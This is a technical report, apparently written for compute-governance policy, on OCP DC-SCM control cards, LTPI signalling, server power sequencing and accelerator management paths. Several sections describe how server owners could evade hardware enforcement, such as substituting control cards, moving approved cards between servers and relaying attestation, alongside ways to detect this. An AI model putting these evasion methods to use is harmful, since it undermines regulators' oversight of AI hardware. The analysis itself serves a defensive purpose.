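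The processors and memory stay on the main board. When the server starts, the host reads its first instructions from flash on the card, so an Argus server can't boot normally with the slot empty.

Like Cerberus, the AST1060 checks firmware at start-up and can filter flash commands. It can filter these commands on up to four buses, and can also filter several of the management buses that the BMC uses to reach power supplies, drive backplanes and voltage regulators. Without this filtering, a compromised BMC could send those parts harmful settings.

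One reason to put management and security parts on a separate card is that management hardware changes more slowly than processors. According to Cloudflare, the expansion links in its new servers ran at 32 billion transfers per second, while those of the AST2600 management controller ran at 5 billion. With a separate card, an operator can keep the card when it buys a faster main board, or replace only the card, for example to add a root of trust that supports quantum-resistant signatures. A server maker can also sell the same main board with different cards for different customers.

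The shared connector also lets suppliers offer different designs. Axiado's cards combine the BMC, platform root of trust, TPM and programmable logic in one chip, according to eeNews Europe's *OCP-compliant data center security modules*. A regulator that had approved the AST1060 would have to review Axiado's chip separately, even though both companies build to version 2.0 of the standard.

### What crosses the connector

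The connector for version 2 cards has 168 contacts, according to Antmicro's *DC-SCM Breakout Board*. In Argus, they do the following jobs:

| Job | What the contacts carry |
|---|---|
| Power | A 12-volt standby supply from the main board to the card |
| Presence and sequencing | Signals that show the card is in place and control when the main board gets standby power |
| Boot flash and TPM | SPI buses on which the host reads its boot firmware and talks to the TPM |
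| Sensors and inventory | I2C and I3C buses to memory modules, power supplies, voltage regulators and other parts |
| Host communication | PCIe, USB and eSPI links between the host and the BMC |
| Reset | Signals that hold the main board in reset or release it |
| Debug | Serial consoles, and a JTAG test interface |
| Shared network | A link through which the BMC can use a network card on the main board |
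| Everything else | LTPI, which carries many slow signals together |

Some of these connections give the card deep access to the main board. Through JTAG, the BMC can reprogram logic chips on the board and may be able to use the host processor's debugging functions. On Intel boards, Argus also reserves an I3C bus for attesting the processor, so the card can query it without help from the operating system.

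The contacts have different lengths. The spreadsheet *DC-SCI Pin Definition* requires the ground contacts to touch first as the card slides in, and the power and presence contacts to touch later. The main board should keep the card unpowered until the presence contacts show that the card is fully inserted. The standard doesn't support replacing the card while it has power, so a technician has to shut the server down first.

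### How LTPI carries many signals over a few wires

A main board has dozens of slow signals that the card needs to read or set, such as resets, fault warnings and requests to reduce power. Giving each its own contact would require a much larger connector. LTPI, the LVDS Tunneling Protocol and Interface, sends them together over four pairs of wires. In LVDS, or low-voltage differential signaling, each pair carries a signal and its inverse, so interference that affects both wires equally largely cancels out.

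One pair carries data from the card to the main board and another carries data back, according to Antmicro's *Improvements to DC-SCM 2.1 reference platform* (2026). The other two carry clock signals, which tell the receiver when to read each bit. (Antmicro is an engineering company that publishes open hardware designs.)

Each end needs a programmable logic chip to combine the signals and separate them again. To slow down an overheating host, for example, the BMC changes the throttle signal, and the chip on the card copies the new value into a frame, a short block of bits. The chip on the main board receives the frame and changes the matching output, which slows the host. LTPI can also relay traffic from I2C buses and serial consoles this way.

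Both chips must assign the same meaning to each bit. In Argus, the throttle signal is number 8 in its group. If the main board's chip used number 8 for something else, the frame would arrive intact but the wrong output would change.

Intel's *LVDS Tunneling Protocol and Interface (LTPI) IP User Guide* (2025) lists a type of frame for each stage of link setup. The chips detect each other and choose a speed that both support. They then advertise their capabilities, agree on a configuration and begin normal operation. This procedure lets a fast chip work with a slower one, but it can't make up for a missing circuit or determine what an unfamiliar signal is for.

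Argus has places for 16 urgent signals and 24 less urgent ones, though some of these places are unused. The urgent group includes several resets and a signal for devices to cut their power use quickly. The main standby signals also have their own contacts, presumably because the main board's chip may not have power when the card needs to send the first one.

The AST1060 doesn't authenticate the configuration of the card's programmable chip. Nguyen and colleagues rely instead on the Lattice chip's own secure boot, which can detect malicious code and recover from corruption. The chip drives both the standby-enable signal and the main board's standby reset, so a verifier that received only the AST1060's measurements of the BMC and boot firmware could miss a change to the chip that passes on their power commands.

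### How an Argus server powers on

Nguyen and colleagues divide the start into power states. Without the electrical details, the sequence is:

1. The power supply sends 12-volt standby power to the main board. If the card is fully in place, a protective switch on the board passes the power on to it.
2. The AST1060 checks its own firmware and starts.
3. The AST1060 checks the BMC's firmware. If the first copy fails, it tries a fallback copy, and if that fails too, the BMC doesn't start.
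4. It checks the UEFI image in the same way. (UEFI is the standard that the host's boot firmware follows.) If a copy passes, the AST1060 releases its hold on the main board's reset, but the board's standby circuits are still off.
5. The BMC reads a small memory chip that identifies the main board. The card powers this chip through the connector, so the BMC can read it while the rest of the board is off.
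6. If the BMC recognises the board, the card sends the standby-enable signal. The main board turns on its standby circuits and reports when their voltages are stable, and the card releases the standby reset.
7. The programmable chip on the main board prepares the host processor, which stays off.
8. When someone asks for the host to start, the BMC grants permission. The main board's chip turns on the remaining supplies in order, and the processor begins reading the firmware that the AST1060 checked in step 4.

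In step 5, the BMC can also authenticate the main board cryptographically. This is optional in Argus, but HPE pairs its cards and boards so that the system can detect an unauthorised replacement board, according to HPE's *Security management of DC-SCM*.

The card can therefore stop a server from starting by holding the reset, withholding the standby-enable signal or preventing the host from powering on. It can also withdraw that signal later, which Nguyen and colleagues call a virtual reseat. The main board's supplies then shut off, or fall below 5% of their normal voltage, until the card restores the signal. This has nearly the same effect as unplugging the board and plugging it back in, so an operator can use it on a board that has stopped responding.

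A regulator might want the card to withhold the same signal from a server without a valid licence. Software on the host couldn't override that directly, because the host would have no power. But the main board switches its own supplies in response to the signal, so an owner could in principle alter the board to ignore it. The host would still need a source of boot firmware.

Whether the signal is sent also depends on the BMC's firmware, and an owner who holds the signing keys that the AST1060 accepts can approve a version that always grants power.

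### From version 1.0 to version 2.1

By September 2021, the control card standard had reached version 1.0 and engineers were drafting its successor. Version 2.0 followed on 27 July 2022, and LTPI was its main addition. Both versions have a single contact for interrupts (requests for attention) on one of the card's SPI buses, but in version 2.0 a main board that needs more interrupts has to send them through LTPI.

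The change log in *DC-SCI Pin Definition* shows how companies negotiated the new layout. HPE wanted a USB option on contacts meant for PCIe. IBM asked for one group of contacts to work the same way whether the card managed one host computer or two. The engineers also added an option to reverse the direction of two USB links for a single company, a use labeled "very atypical" in the log. They removed two proposed LTPI data lanes because nobody had asked for them.

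These compromises probably made it easier for competitors to accept one connector. They also left many contacts with several possible functions, and some with several possible voltages.

Version 2.1 is a smaller revision. The version the OCP was finalising in March 2023 added two vertical card shapes, more options for boards with two host computers, and another use for one of the debug contacts, and it made corrections (Open Compute Project's *DC-MHS 03-15-23* (2023)). Version 2.1 has its own LTPI specification, revision 1.1, according to Lattice Semiconductor's *DC-SCM LVDS Tunneling Protocol and Interface (LTPI) IP Core*. Lattice's *LVDS Tunneling Protocol and Interface Reference Design* mentions compliance with version 2.2, but recent cards from Flex and Antmicro follow 2.1.

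### What the standard requires

Nguyen and colleagues identify many of the places where Argus follows the 2.0 base specification, and Cloudflare describes the choices that it documented because the specification left some design items open. Together they give this picture:

| Part of the design | Treatment in version 2.0 |
|---|---|
| Connector | Standard size and contact positions |
| Use of the contacts | A list of permitted functions, with alternatives for many contacts |
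| Power states | Standard order |
| Identity of the main board | Required record, with 32 bytes for the maker's own data |
| BMC and root-of-trust chips | Implementer's choice |
| Card shape | Implementer's choice among standard shapes |
| Lock and faceplate details | Implementer's choice |
| Intrusion signal | Optional |

The sources disagree about how firmly the standard requires a root of trust. Electronic Design reports that version 2.0 calls for a hardware root of trust that attests the BMC and boot firmware. But AIC's *DC-SCM* lists the root-of-trust module as optional on a card that the server maker says follows version 2.1. Whatever the base specification requires, a regulator shouldn't assume that every product sold as a DC-SCM card contains a root of trust. A rule would need to require one by name and state which firmware it must check.

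### Why a matching connector isn't enough

A card can follow the standard and still not work in a particular server, most obviously because it is the wrong shape. Argus is a horizontal card that slides in level with the main board, while Axiado also sells vertical cards and one that sits inside the server (Axiado's *Smart Secure Control Modules (SCM)* (2024)). A vertical card won't fit a slot designed for Argus, even if its contacts carry the same signals.

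Even if the card fits, its contacts may not have the functions the main board needs. One pair can carry a PCIe lane, the clock for a second LTPI link, or a video signal. Argus leaves that pair unconnected, so a main board that depended on a second LTPI link would not get its clock there. Argus also manages only one host computer. Some boards hold two and need another set of connections for the second host's boot firmware. Axiado offers a card for up to four hosts.

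Cards can also be incompatible because they use LTPI differently. Argus uses the link for simple on-off signals and gives its I2C buses their own contacts. In an Antmicro demonstration, the control card reached the main board's temperature sensors and fan controllers through I2C buses carried inside the LTPI link. An Argus card in that server probably wouldn't be able to reach those sensors until an engineer reprogrammed the card's logic chip.

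The BMC's firmware must also include support for the main board. Cloudflare's single firmware image contains a device tree for each server, which is a file describing which parts connect to which pins. The BMC uses the board's identity record to select the right one. If it can't identify the board, it loads a minimal configuration and the start-up sequence halts. The BMC then offers a remote console, basic power commands and firmware updates, and runs the fans at 80%. An administrator can install firmware that supports the board, if it exists.

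The standard allows a card to draw more standby power than many power supplies provide, so the server's designer has to make sure enough is available.

Product descriptions reflect these limits. AIC provides its 2.1 card with its own Jupiter main board. Flex sells one card for servers with the version 2.0 pin layout and another for servers with the "2.1 Type 1" layout.

### Attempts to make cards interchangeable

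The Type 1 label appears to come from an effort to reduce this variety. The 2.0 identity record has a field for the type of DC-SCM design, but version 2.0 defined no types. In 2023, the DC-SCM group was working on a design called "HPM Common Circuits Type 1", meant to give main boards consistent control circuits regardless of processor. A Type 1 card and a Type 1 board should therefore agree on many of the choices that version 2.0 left open.

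The OCP also has a family of main-board standards, the Data Center Modular Hardware System (DC-MHS), which uses the control card as a building block. DC-MHS and DC-SCM are separately governed groups, according to the Open Compute Project's *Modular Hardware System*. The main-board standards distinguish required features from recommended ones. For example, they recommend that a full-width board have six expansion connectors of a certain type. A board with fewer still complies but may not work in a different application.

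Another approach uses a DC-MHS plug-and-play standard, under which the main board stores a structured file that lists its parts and connections. According to Antmicro, the card's programmable chip can read this file and reconfigure itself to match the board before the host starts. This could solve much of the LTPI problem if the board maker writes an accurate file and the card's chip has the necessary circuits.

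For now, a regulator that issued one approved card would have to adapt it to many main boards or limit the rule to servers that share a layout such as Type 1. Incompatibility would also hinder an owner who wanted to swap an approved card for an unapproved one. But a large cloud company may already maintain BMC firmware for its servers and have engineers who can modify it. Incompatibility would therefore probably hinder the regulator more than the companies with the most AI hardware. A written requirement that each maker implements on its own cards would avoid the problem but would leave more designs to check.

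### Recent cards from Flex and Antmicro

Flex (2025), a contract manufacturer, offers conventional cards. Its SCM202A follows version 2.0 and its SCM202B follows version 2.1. Both use the same Aspeed chips as Argus for the BMC and root of trust, and both come with a TPM module. Flex supplies OpenBMC, a widely used open-source firmware for BMCs, and can qualify other management software at a customer's request. The same hardware can therefore run different firmware, so a regulator couldn't use the model number to determine what the card does.

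Antmicro's card is more experimental. In October 2025, the company released an open hardware design for DC-SCM 2.1, which others can copy and modify. The card's main components are an NXP processor, which runs OpenBMC, and a Lattice programmable chip. Both sit on a 45-millimetre square module that a manufacturer solders onto a larger carrier board. The Lattice chip collects sensor data, adapts the card to different main boards and serves as the root of trust. Antmicro plans a version with a newer Lattice chip that supports quantum-resistant cryptography.

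The carrier board has a slot for a flash chip that holds the host's boot firmware, and the design allows that flash to connect directly to the main board. With that wiring, nothing on the card would filter the host's flash commands the way the AST1060 does in Argus. A manufacturer could change the wiring, but a regulator would need to check how each version connects the flash.

In April 2026, Antmicro gave more details of its demonstration. The company had connected the card to an Intel main board, read temperatures near the processor's air inlet and outlet, and controlled the fans. Both the card and the board complied with OCP standards, but Antmicro still had to modify Lattice's LTPI design and configure the chip at each end. The test shows that an independently designed card can manage another company's board after some engineering work. However, Antmicro used only basic I2C and on-off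 signals, and controlling fans is much easier than protecting boot firmware.

The April update also included a new version of Antmicro's breakout board, a small test board that powers a control card and exposes its connections. It works with version 2 cards, including Antmicro's own. Engineers can use it to develop and debug a card's firmware without a server. An independent reviewer could also use it to test an approved card, and an owner could use it to prepare a substitute card.

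## Replacing the control card: what is lost and what can be detected

Most of the parts that check a server's firmware and report on it can sit on the control card, so someone who replaces the card replaces them too. Detection afterwards depends on the parts that remain, mainly the main board, processors and accelerators, and on records kept outside the server.

### What leaves with the card

When a technician takes out an Argus card, the following go with it:

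- The rules on which firmware may run. The AST1060 checks firmware using keys on the card, so a new card brings its own rules.
- The keys that sign reports. The root of trust and the TPM hold private keys that another card can't reproduce.
- The BMC's firmware and the host's boot firmware. Commercial cards from Flex have redundant flash for both, so the backup copies leave as well.
- The BMC's accounts, settings and event log, unless the owner has saved them elsewhere.

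The accelerators, processors and network cards keep their own firmware when the control card is replaced, and those with their own root of trust can still sign reports. A substitute card can drop these reports but can't alter them unnoticed. If it passes them on, a regulator that only wants to know which firmware the accelerators run loses little. But a regulator could lose the whole safeguard if it relies on the card to log activity or withhold power.

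The TPM is a special case because Argus puts it on a small removable module. A technician can move the module to the new card so that disk encryption and other software that needs the TPM's keys keep working. The TPM's identity therefore doesn't identify the card, and a verifier that recognises a server only by its TPM could miss the replacement.

### Why the card has to be replaceable

Control cards can fail, and server makers treat replacing them as routine service. Lenovo's *Install the Datacenter Secure Control Module (DC-SCM)* tells technicians to power off the server and disconnect its power cords and external cables first. HPE diagnoses card and main-board failures separately and sends only the failed part, according to a copy of an HPE service notice on BugZero, a database of product defects.

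If a company had 100,000 servers and 2% of their cards failed each year (an invented rate), its technicians would replace 2,000 cards a year, or five or six a day. A ban on replacing cards would put the affected servers out of use or force the company to replace main boards that still worked. It would also stop the company from replacing cards whose root of trust has a serious flaw in its read-only code, which no update can fix.

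An owner can hide an improper replacement among legitimate ones. In both cases, the server stops responding, then returns with a new card and measurement registers that have restarted from zero. A verifier can detect the change but can't determine the reason for it.

### Five cases

The table assumes a server built like Argus. The remote verifier requests signed reports from the individual devices and has a list of the identities and firmware it has approved for each server.

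| Case | What the server detects locally | What the remote verifier detects |
|---|---|---|
| Approved card with changed firmware | BMC or boot firmware without an accepted signature | An unfamiliar hash, if the report covers the changed part |
| Approved card from another server | Nothing, unless the maker pairs cards with boards | A genuine card with the wrong identity for this server |
| Unapproved card | Possibly nothing, if the card is compatible | No report from the card, or one without an approved certificate |
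| Replaced host board | An unsupported model, or a different board of the same model if the card authenticates boards | A different identity, if the board or its processors sign reports |
| Card absent | The host can't start normally | No reports through the card |

The local check doesn't stop an owner who has the signing keys from running changed firmware, so the regulator depends on the remote verifier. The verifier may not receive a measurement of every part, such as the programmable logic chip on an Argus card. The equivalent chip on an Axiado card has no secure boot in revision 0.91 of the design, according to Open Compute Project's *Project Tahoe DC-SCM Board Specification* (2023).

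An owner with more servers than approved cards could move cards between servers before scheduled checks, so that each server appeared compliant when it was checked. The verifier can make this harder by requesting reports from all the servers at once, because a technician has to shut down both servers to move a card.

An unapproved card can't sign as an approved one. But its owner could withhold the card's reports and claim that it was faulty, so the regulator would need to set a deadline for repairs.

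The host board can also be replaced while the card stays the same. If an owner moved an approved card to a larger machine, the card's report would look the same as before. To detect this, the verifier needs a signature from something on the new board, such as a processor with Caliptra.

An Argus host can't start normally without the card, but the verifier can't distinguish a missing card from a network failure or an ordinary shutdown, because it receives no response in any of these cases.

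### Which side checks the other

At power-on, an Argus card must read the main board's identity record before it switches on the board's standby circuits. According to Nguyen and colleagues, the record contains the versions of the control card standard and LTPI that the board follows, and has space for the maker's board ID and type.

This is a compatibility check. The record's checksums catch accidental corruption, but anyone who can write a record can also compute the right checksums. If two boards carry the same record, the card has to use cryptographic authentication to tell them apart, which is optional in Argus.

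The main board checks much less. It can detect that a card is in place, and it turns on its circuits when the card signals it to, but it doesn't request the card's identity at any step in the sequence.

Tahoe uses the same sequence, in which reading the board's record is required and authenticating the board is optional. According to their documentation, both designs' power states follow the version 2.0 base specification, so the sequence is good but indirect evidence that version 2.0 doesn't require the board to authenticate the card. Neither design establishes whether version 2.1 requires this check, and a board maker could add it under either version.

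The check is also one-way because most of the main board has no power until the card sends its signal, so the board can't do much checking before then. In addition, an operator worried about outsiders usually chooses its own cards and wants them to take control of whatever board they are in.

### What the screws, lock and intrusion signal prove

A screw fastens the Argus card's bracket to the chassis, and an internal lock holds the card in its tray so that nobody can easily pull it out from the back of the server. Releasing the lock requires opening the chassis. Nguyen and colleagues intend this to prevent both accidental and deliberate removal.

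The screw keeps the card seated, but its presence doesn't show that the card is the original. If the lock is undamaged, anyone who removed the card probably opened the chassis first. Neither the screw nor the lock keeps a record. Argus specifies a tamper-proof screw only for the TPM module, where it slows removal but doesn't show whether someone with the right tool has removed the module.

A switch on the main board changes the optional intrusion signal when someone opens the chassis cover, and the BMC or a latching circuit on the card stores the event. A coin-cell battery powers the detection circuit, so it can detect the opening even while the server is unplugged.

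If the switch and wiring were intact, the intrusion record proves that the cover was open at some point. It doesn't show whether someone replaced the card or a memory module. It is also stored on the card, so removing the card removes the evidence that the chassis was opened. The new card might record its own event if the cover is still open when the technician installs it, but its firmware controls whether that event is reported.

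An intrusion signal would be more useful to a regulator if the main board also kept a record, or if the BMC immediately reported each event to an outside system. The outside system might still receive nothing if the technician disconnected the server first.

### HPE's pairing of card and board

On several HPE servers, the control card carries iLO, HPE's management controller, and HPE adds a cryptographic pairing that it calls binding. It presents binding as a way to detect an unauthorised main board. Its guide to iLO 7 (HPE, 2025) also lists authentication of the host processor module among the security topics. HPE doesn't claim that the board can detect an unauthorised card.

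An administrator re-pairs the two parts by sending a command to iLO through Redfish. They then check that iLO reports the board's authentication status as "Success", and cut and restore the mains power. The account needs both the Administrator role and the Recovery Set privilege, or iLO returns an error. The server's security jumper must also be disabled.

HPE's documents differ on when this is necessary:

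| Document | If the card fails | If the main board fails |
|---|---|---|
| HPE's page on Redfish security | Not discussed | Replace the card too, then pair the two |
| HPE service notice, revised July 2025 | Pair the new card with the existing board | Pair the new board with the existing card |

The service notice is probably the better guide to current repairs, because it names the server models and covers both parts. It may also explain some of the discrepancy. Pairing requires iLO credentials, and if the owner of a server with iLO 6 can't find them, HPE has to send a new card even though only the board failed. The Redfish page mentions iLO 6 but omits this condition from its requirement to replace the card.

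According to a separate HPE advisory, reproduced by BugZero (2025), replacing either part triggers a synchronisation when the server first starts, which takes about 30 minutes and needs no manual action. The advisory doesn't mention pairing or credentials, so the synchronisation appears to be a different process. A regulator might ask about an unusually long restart, but it would be weak evidence of a replacement.

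### Whom the pairing protects

HPE's pairing could help a company catch a thief or repair contractor who swaps a main board without permission. The contractor might lack an account with the necessary privileges, in which case the company's administrators would discover the swap when they checked the status.

Pairing offers much less protection if the company itself orders the swap. Its administrators can install the new board, re-pair it with the card and get the status "Success". That status shows only that the board matches the card's current pairing, not that it is the board a regulator approved last year. To establish that, the regulator would need its own record of the board's identity and a signed response from the board.

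Replacing the card may be even easier. The service notice says that iLO credentials are on a tag attached to the card and that a new card comes with new ones. Whoever receives a new card therefore has the credentials to pair it with an existing board. The notice doesn't mention any approval from the old card, which would be impractical if that card had failed. It also allows an HPE engineer without credentials to replace a main board and leave the customer to complete the pairing later.

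This is reasonable for a product the customer owns. HPE wants a legitimate administrator to be able to repair the server, and the administrator doesn't want to wait for the manufacturer's permission. But a pairing that constrained the administrator would have to require someone else's approval, such as a signature from the manufacturer or a registry outside the company.

Logs alone don't solve this. HPE's iLO 7 guide covers clearing iLO's event log and sending log entries to a remote server. A regulator would therefore want the log entry for any re-pairing to be sent off-site immediately, and would want to know which firmware generated it.

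### Compared with a soldered management controller

Cloudflare notes that older servers usually had the BMC on the main board. A soldered BMC is harder to evade than a plug-in card, but how much harder depends on the method the owner uses.

Standard cards make a physical substitute cheaper. Another company can copy the published Argus design or the open-source card from Antmicro (2025). Antmicro had earlier worked with Google and IBM on cards with reprogrammable hardware that engineers could adapt to different servers. A buyer may not need to build a card at all. Open Compute Project's *Axiado 1U Smart SCM (DC-SCM 2.0)* advertises one for various main boards with one or two host computers. Compatibility problems remain, but an owner only has to solve them once for each server model.

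The owner of a server with a soldered BMC can still install different firmware through the normal update process or by reprogramming the flash chip. A well-equipped repair shop can also replace the BMC chip. So soldering doesn't protect against an owner whose firmware the root of trust accepts. Such an owner wouldn't need a new card in a modular server either, because they could change the firmware on the old one.

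The card's removability matters most when the approved card would otherwise limit what its owner can change, for example by accepting only firmware that a regulator has approved. If the same root of trust were soldered to the main board, the owner would have to rework every board or buy replacements. With a plug-in card, the owner could replace the whole card without having to defeat its strong security chip.

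Removability also makes evasion easier to reverse. An owner could put the approved card back before an inspection, leaving no solder marks or damaged board as evidence. This seems a bigger disadvantage than the price of a substitute card, which is likely to be small compared with that of eight accelerators.

On the other hand, an inspector can remove a card and send it to a laboratory without taking the accelerators away. If the regulator finds a flaw in the root of trust, the owner can replace the cards without scrapping the main boards. A modular design makes both evasion and correction easier. A regulator could restrict which cards the rest of the server accepts and still keep most of the benefit of easier correction.

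### Checks on the main board and accelerators

A main board could authenticate the card before letting the host start. The card would turn on the board's standby circuits as usual. A root of trust on the board would then send the card a random number $n$, and the card would return

$$\sigma = \mathrm{Sign}(k_C,\; n \,\|\, b \,\|\, m)$$

where $k_C$ is the card's private key, $b$ is the board's identity and $m$ is the measurements of the card's firmware. The board would check the card's certificate, signature and measurements, and keep the processors off if any of them failed. Including $b$ would stop someone from reusing an answer that the card had given to a different board.

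The designer would have to choose which cards the board accepts. Accepting only one particular card would give the strongest protection, but every repair would need outside approval. Accepting any card from an approved maker would make repairs easier and still block unapproved cards, and the verifier could look for approved cards that had moved between servers.

The board would also need a current list of acceptable firmware, and its own root of trust would need protection from the owner. An owner might still alter the board to ignore the result of the firmware check, but would have to modify each main board, so replacing the plug-in card would lose much of its advantage as a means of evasion.

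Another option is to pair the card with the accelerators, which could run at full speed only after receiving a signed, fresh message from an approved card. The owner could still replace the card or main board, but the accelerators, which are the expensive parts and the ones the rule covers, would stop working normally. HPE's pairing covers the card and main board, so this would need new accelerator firmware and probably the chipmaker's cooperation.

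Repairs would be the main difficulty. If one card failed, all eight accelerators in the server could be unusable until someone approved a replacement. A cloud company would want that approval within minutes, at any hour. The approving organisation would also become a target for attackers. The accelerators might keep working for a few days without approval, but an owner could use that time to run them with an unapproved card.

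Pairing also wouldn't prove that the approved card controlled the server, because an owner could keep the card elsewhere and relay its messages, just as they could relay attestation reports.

### Registries and inspections

A registry would work with existing servers whose cards have certified identities. For each server, it would list the card, main board and accelerators, with the dates each was installed and removed. When a card failed, the owner would report its replacement and return the old card or prove that it no longer worked. Otherwise the owner could stockpile approved cards by falsely reporting them as broken.

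Makers already have some of the necessary records. HPE (2024) lists platform certificates and a tool for verifying them among its server security features. A platform certificate is a signed description of a server's components, so a registry could start from the certificates that makers issue. A certificate would go out of date after a repair unless someone issued a new one. If it also identified the server by a TPM on the control card, replacing the card and TPM together would mean the certificate no longer identified that server.

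Someone other than the owner has to hold the registry, or at least a copy that the owner can't rewrite. Remote checks can then flag a card that stops reporting, a new card with no repair record, or the same card identity in two places. None of these proves evasion, but inspectors can use them to decide where to look.

An inspector can confirm that the card in the slot is the one in the registry, that it is connected normally, and that it answers a fresh challenge. Numbered seals on the chassis would give some evidence that nobody had opened it since the last visit. Repairs also break seals, so a technician would have to record each replacement.

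Inspectors don't need to visit every server. If a fraction $f$ of a large fleet has substitute cards and the inspectors check $k$ servers at random, the chance of finding at least one substitute is approximately

$$P = 1 - (1-f)^k$$

If 1,000 servers in a fleet of 100,000 have substitute cards ($f = 0.01$), checking 300 servers gives about a 95% chance of finding at least one substitute. This assumes that the inspectors choose the servers themselves and can recognise a substitute.

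An inspection can catch substituted cards only if the company doesn't have time to put all the approved ones back first. If each swap took 15 minutes, restoring 1,000 cards would take 250 hours of work, or 25 hours for a team of ten. An inspector who gave two hours' notice would still find most of the substitutes, but one who gave a week's notice might find none.

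## OCP accelerator modules and baseboards: the management path to AI chips

A control card can enforce a rule on AI chips only if the chips act on its commands. In a server with eight accelerators, the card's BMC usually passes commands to another management computer on the accelerator board. The host processors have a separate connection to the chips.

### The module and its baseboard

Ordinary expansion cards are a poor way to connect several accelerators because fast signals weaken in the card's edge connector and cables between cards are awkward to service. In March 2019, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu contributed a design for a flat module, the OCP Accelerator Module (OAM), according to the Open Compute Project. The OAM is a circuit board with the AI chip on top and two connectors underneath that plug into a larger board, the Universal Baseboard (UBB). The UBB usually holds eight modules,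 supplies their power, and links them to each other and to the host processors. The Open Compute Project's *New Open Accelerator Infrastructure (OAI) Sub-Project to Launch within the OCP Server* groups both boards with a tray, a chassis and a secure control module.

The first specification allowed 350 watts per module at 12 volts or 700 watts at 48 volts, according to Facebook's *Sharing a common form factor for accelerator modules*. The OCP released version 2.0 of the module and baseboard specifications in September 2023. A draft of the module specification from that March, Open Compute Project's *Open Accelerator Infrastructure (OAI)*, gives these details:

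| Feature | Version 2.0 draft |
|---|---|
| Size | 102 by 170 millimetres |
| Power | Up to 1,000 watts, at 44 to 59.5 volts |
| Connectors | Two, each with 172 pairs of contacts for fast signals |
| Links to the host | One or two, with 16 lanes each, such as PCIe |
| Links to other modules | Up to seven, with up to 16 lanes each |
| Required management connections | An I2C, I3C or SMBus interface, and a JTAG test interface |
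| Optional management connections | A serial console, and MCTP over PCIe |

Each module has seven links, so it can connect directly to the other seven modules on its board. The baseboard sets five pins that give each module a position number. A regulator might want a module to report that number, but the number would be only as reliable as the baseboard, which belongs to the owner.

An accelerator receives its work over the host links, while most management commands travel over separate wires, so the module can keep receiving work when those wires carry no traffic.

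### Redfish, PLDM and MCTP

Operators manage the server as a whole through Redfish, the web-style interface. Inside the server, MCTP carries messages between components, and the Platform Level Data Model (PLDM) defines what many of those messages mean, with standard formats for reading sensors, changing settings and updating firmware. DMTF's *MCTP and PLDM Enhacements for OCP Use Cases* describes MCTP and PLDM as tools for communication "inside the box".

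PLDM lets a BMC manage an accelerator it was not programmed to recognise. The accelerator supplies records that list its parts, its sensors and the settings the BMC can change. In *OCP GPU & Accelerator Management Interfaces*, Blocker, Bodner and colleagues give an example in which one record identifies sensor 10 as the temperature of GPU 1 in degrees Celsius, and another identifies control 50 as the power limit for the whole card in watts. The BMC can read these records, find the temperature sensors and use them to control the fans.

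A baseboard with eight modules also contains switches and signal repeaters, so Blocker and colleagues expect it to have its own management controller. Engineers often use the term "satellite management controller" for a small management computer that works under the BMC, such as the one in the GPU tray of NVIDIA's DGX B300. Blocker and colleagues call the baseboard's controller a UBBMC, while Sathappan, Ramachandran and Wu's *GPU Profiles for Hyperscale Use Cases* calls it an accelerator management controller. Single cards can also have a satellite controller. The one on AMD's Alveo cards exchanges PLDM messages with the server's BMC, according to AMD's *Alveo Card Out-of-Band Management Specification for Server BMC*.

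The baseboard's controller has its own Redfish interface, so an operator could get two descriptions of one server. DMTF's *DSP2090* therefore gives guidance on merging the baseboard's description into the BMC's. In an example from DMTF's *OCP Summit 2025 Compute Module Aggregation* (2025), components from the main board and the baseboard appear in the same lists.

### One power limit, from operator to accelerator

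Suppose a data center is short of electricity, and its operator wants to limit accelerator 3 in one server to 700 watts. In outline, the command could travel as follows:

1. The operator's software logs in to the BMC on the control card through Redfish. In the examples in NVIDIA's *Redfish API*, the BMC returns a session token, which the software includes in later requests.
2. The software finds accelerator 3 in the merged list and requests a limit of 700 watts.
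3. The BMC recognises that the accelerator is on the baseboard and sends a Redfish request to the satellite controller there.
4. The satellite controller looks up the accelerator's MCTP address. It sends the new limit over the management wires, either as a PLDM command or in the chipmaker's own format.
5. The accelerator's firmware applies the limit and returns a code for success or failure, which the two controllers pass back.
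6. The operator reads the accelerator's power use by the same route to confirm that the limit is working.

NVIDIA's power-management software follows a slightly different procedure on DGX H100 and H200 systems. It uses a Redfish extension called the Node Manager API, which groups components into a "domain" and applies power policies to the group. A program written for these servers might therefore need changes before it could limit power on another maker's server, even if both use Redfish.

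### What the OCP requires

Microsoft, AMD, Google, Meta and NVIDIA have worked together on common management requirements, according to Converge Digest's *OCP targets standard for GPU management*. Cloud companies were spending a lot of effort to support each new accelerator design, and suppliers had to meet different demands from each customer. Blocker and colleagues at NVIDIA, Microsoft and Google set out an early version of the requirements, numbered 0.5.

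For an accelerator on a single PCIe card, the main mandatory items are:

- A small memory chip that holds the maker's name, product name, part number and serial number.
- The MCTP commands that the BMC uses to discover the card and give it an address. The card should be ready within 60 seconds of receiving power.
- SPDM 1.1 or later, including certificates, a response to a challenge, and signed measurements that are fresh each time.
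- PLDM sensors for temperature, power and health, where the hardware has them. The BMC must be able to read them once a second.
- PLDM controls for a power limit on the whole card, a reset, and a return to default settings, where the hardware supports them.
- PLDM commands for listing and updating firmware.

A baseboard needs the same kind of identification chip and its own management controller with a Redfish interface. Most monitoring and all firmware updates go through Redfish. The baseboard must also support MCTP and PLDM over the management wires for urgent readings such as temperature and power.

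Because of the words "where the hardware supports them", a card that cannot limit its power could still meet these requirements, so a regulator that wanted to use power limits would have to require that function separately. It is also unclear what the reset command restarts. Blocker and colleagues assign it to the management controller in the text, but one of their diagrams attaches it to the whole card. Restarting the controller would probably leave the accelerator's current job running, whereas restarting the card would end it.

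The OCP also has a machine-readable profile of what a baseboard's Redfish interface should provide. It covers processors, memory, ports, sensors, logs, certificates and firmware updates, and marks items as required, recommended or optional. Version 1.0 was up for review in October 2024, according to OCP minutes. Sathappan and colleagues describe a tool that suppliers and cloud companies can use to test a baseboard against the profile. A regulator could run the same test on products from several makers. The test would show that a baseboard provides a power reading in the right format, but not that the reading is accurate.

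### Standard commands and vendor commands

| Function | Standard method | What still depends on the vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Telemetry | Redfish, with PLDM for frequent power and temperature readings | Additional counters and detailed diagnostics |
| Reset | Redfish on a baseboard, PLDM on a card | Which parts restart |
| Power limit | Redfish on a baseboard, PLDM on a card | The permitted range, and the software for setting a limit from the host |
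| Firmware update | Redfish to a baseboard, PLDM to a card or module | The firmware itself and the keys that sign it |
| Attestation | SPDM, which the BMC can request through the baseboard's Redfish interface | The meaning of each measurement and its expected value |

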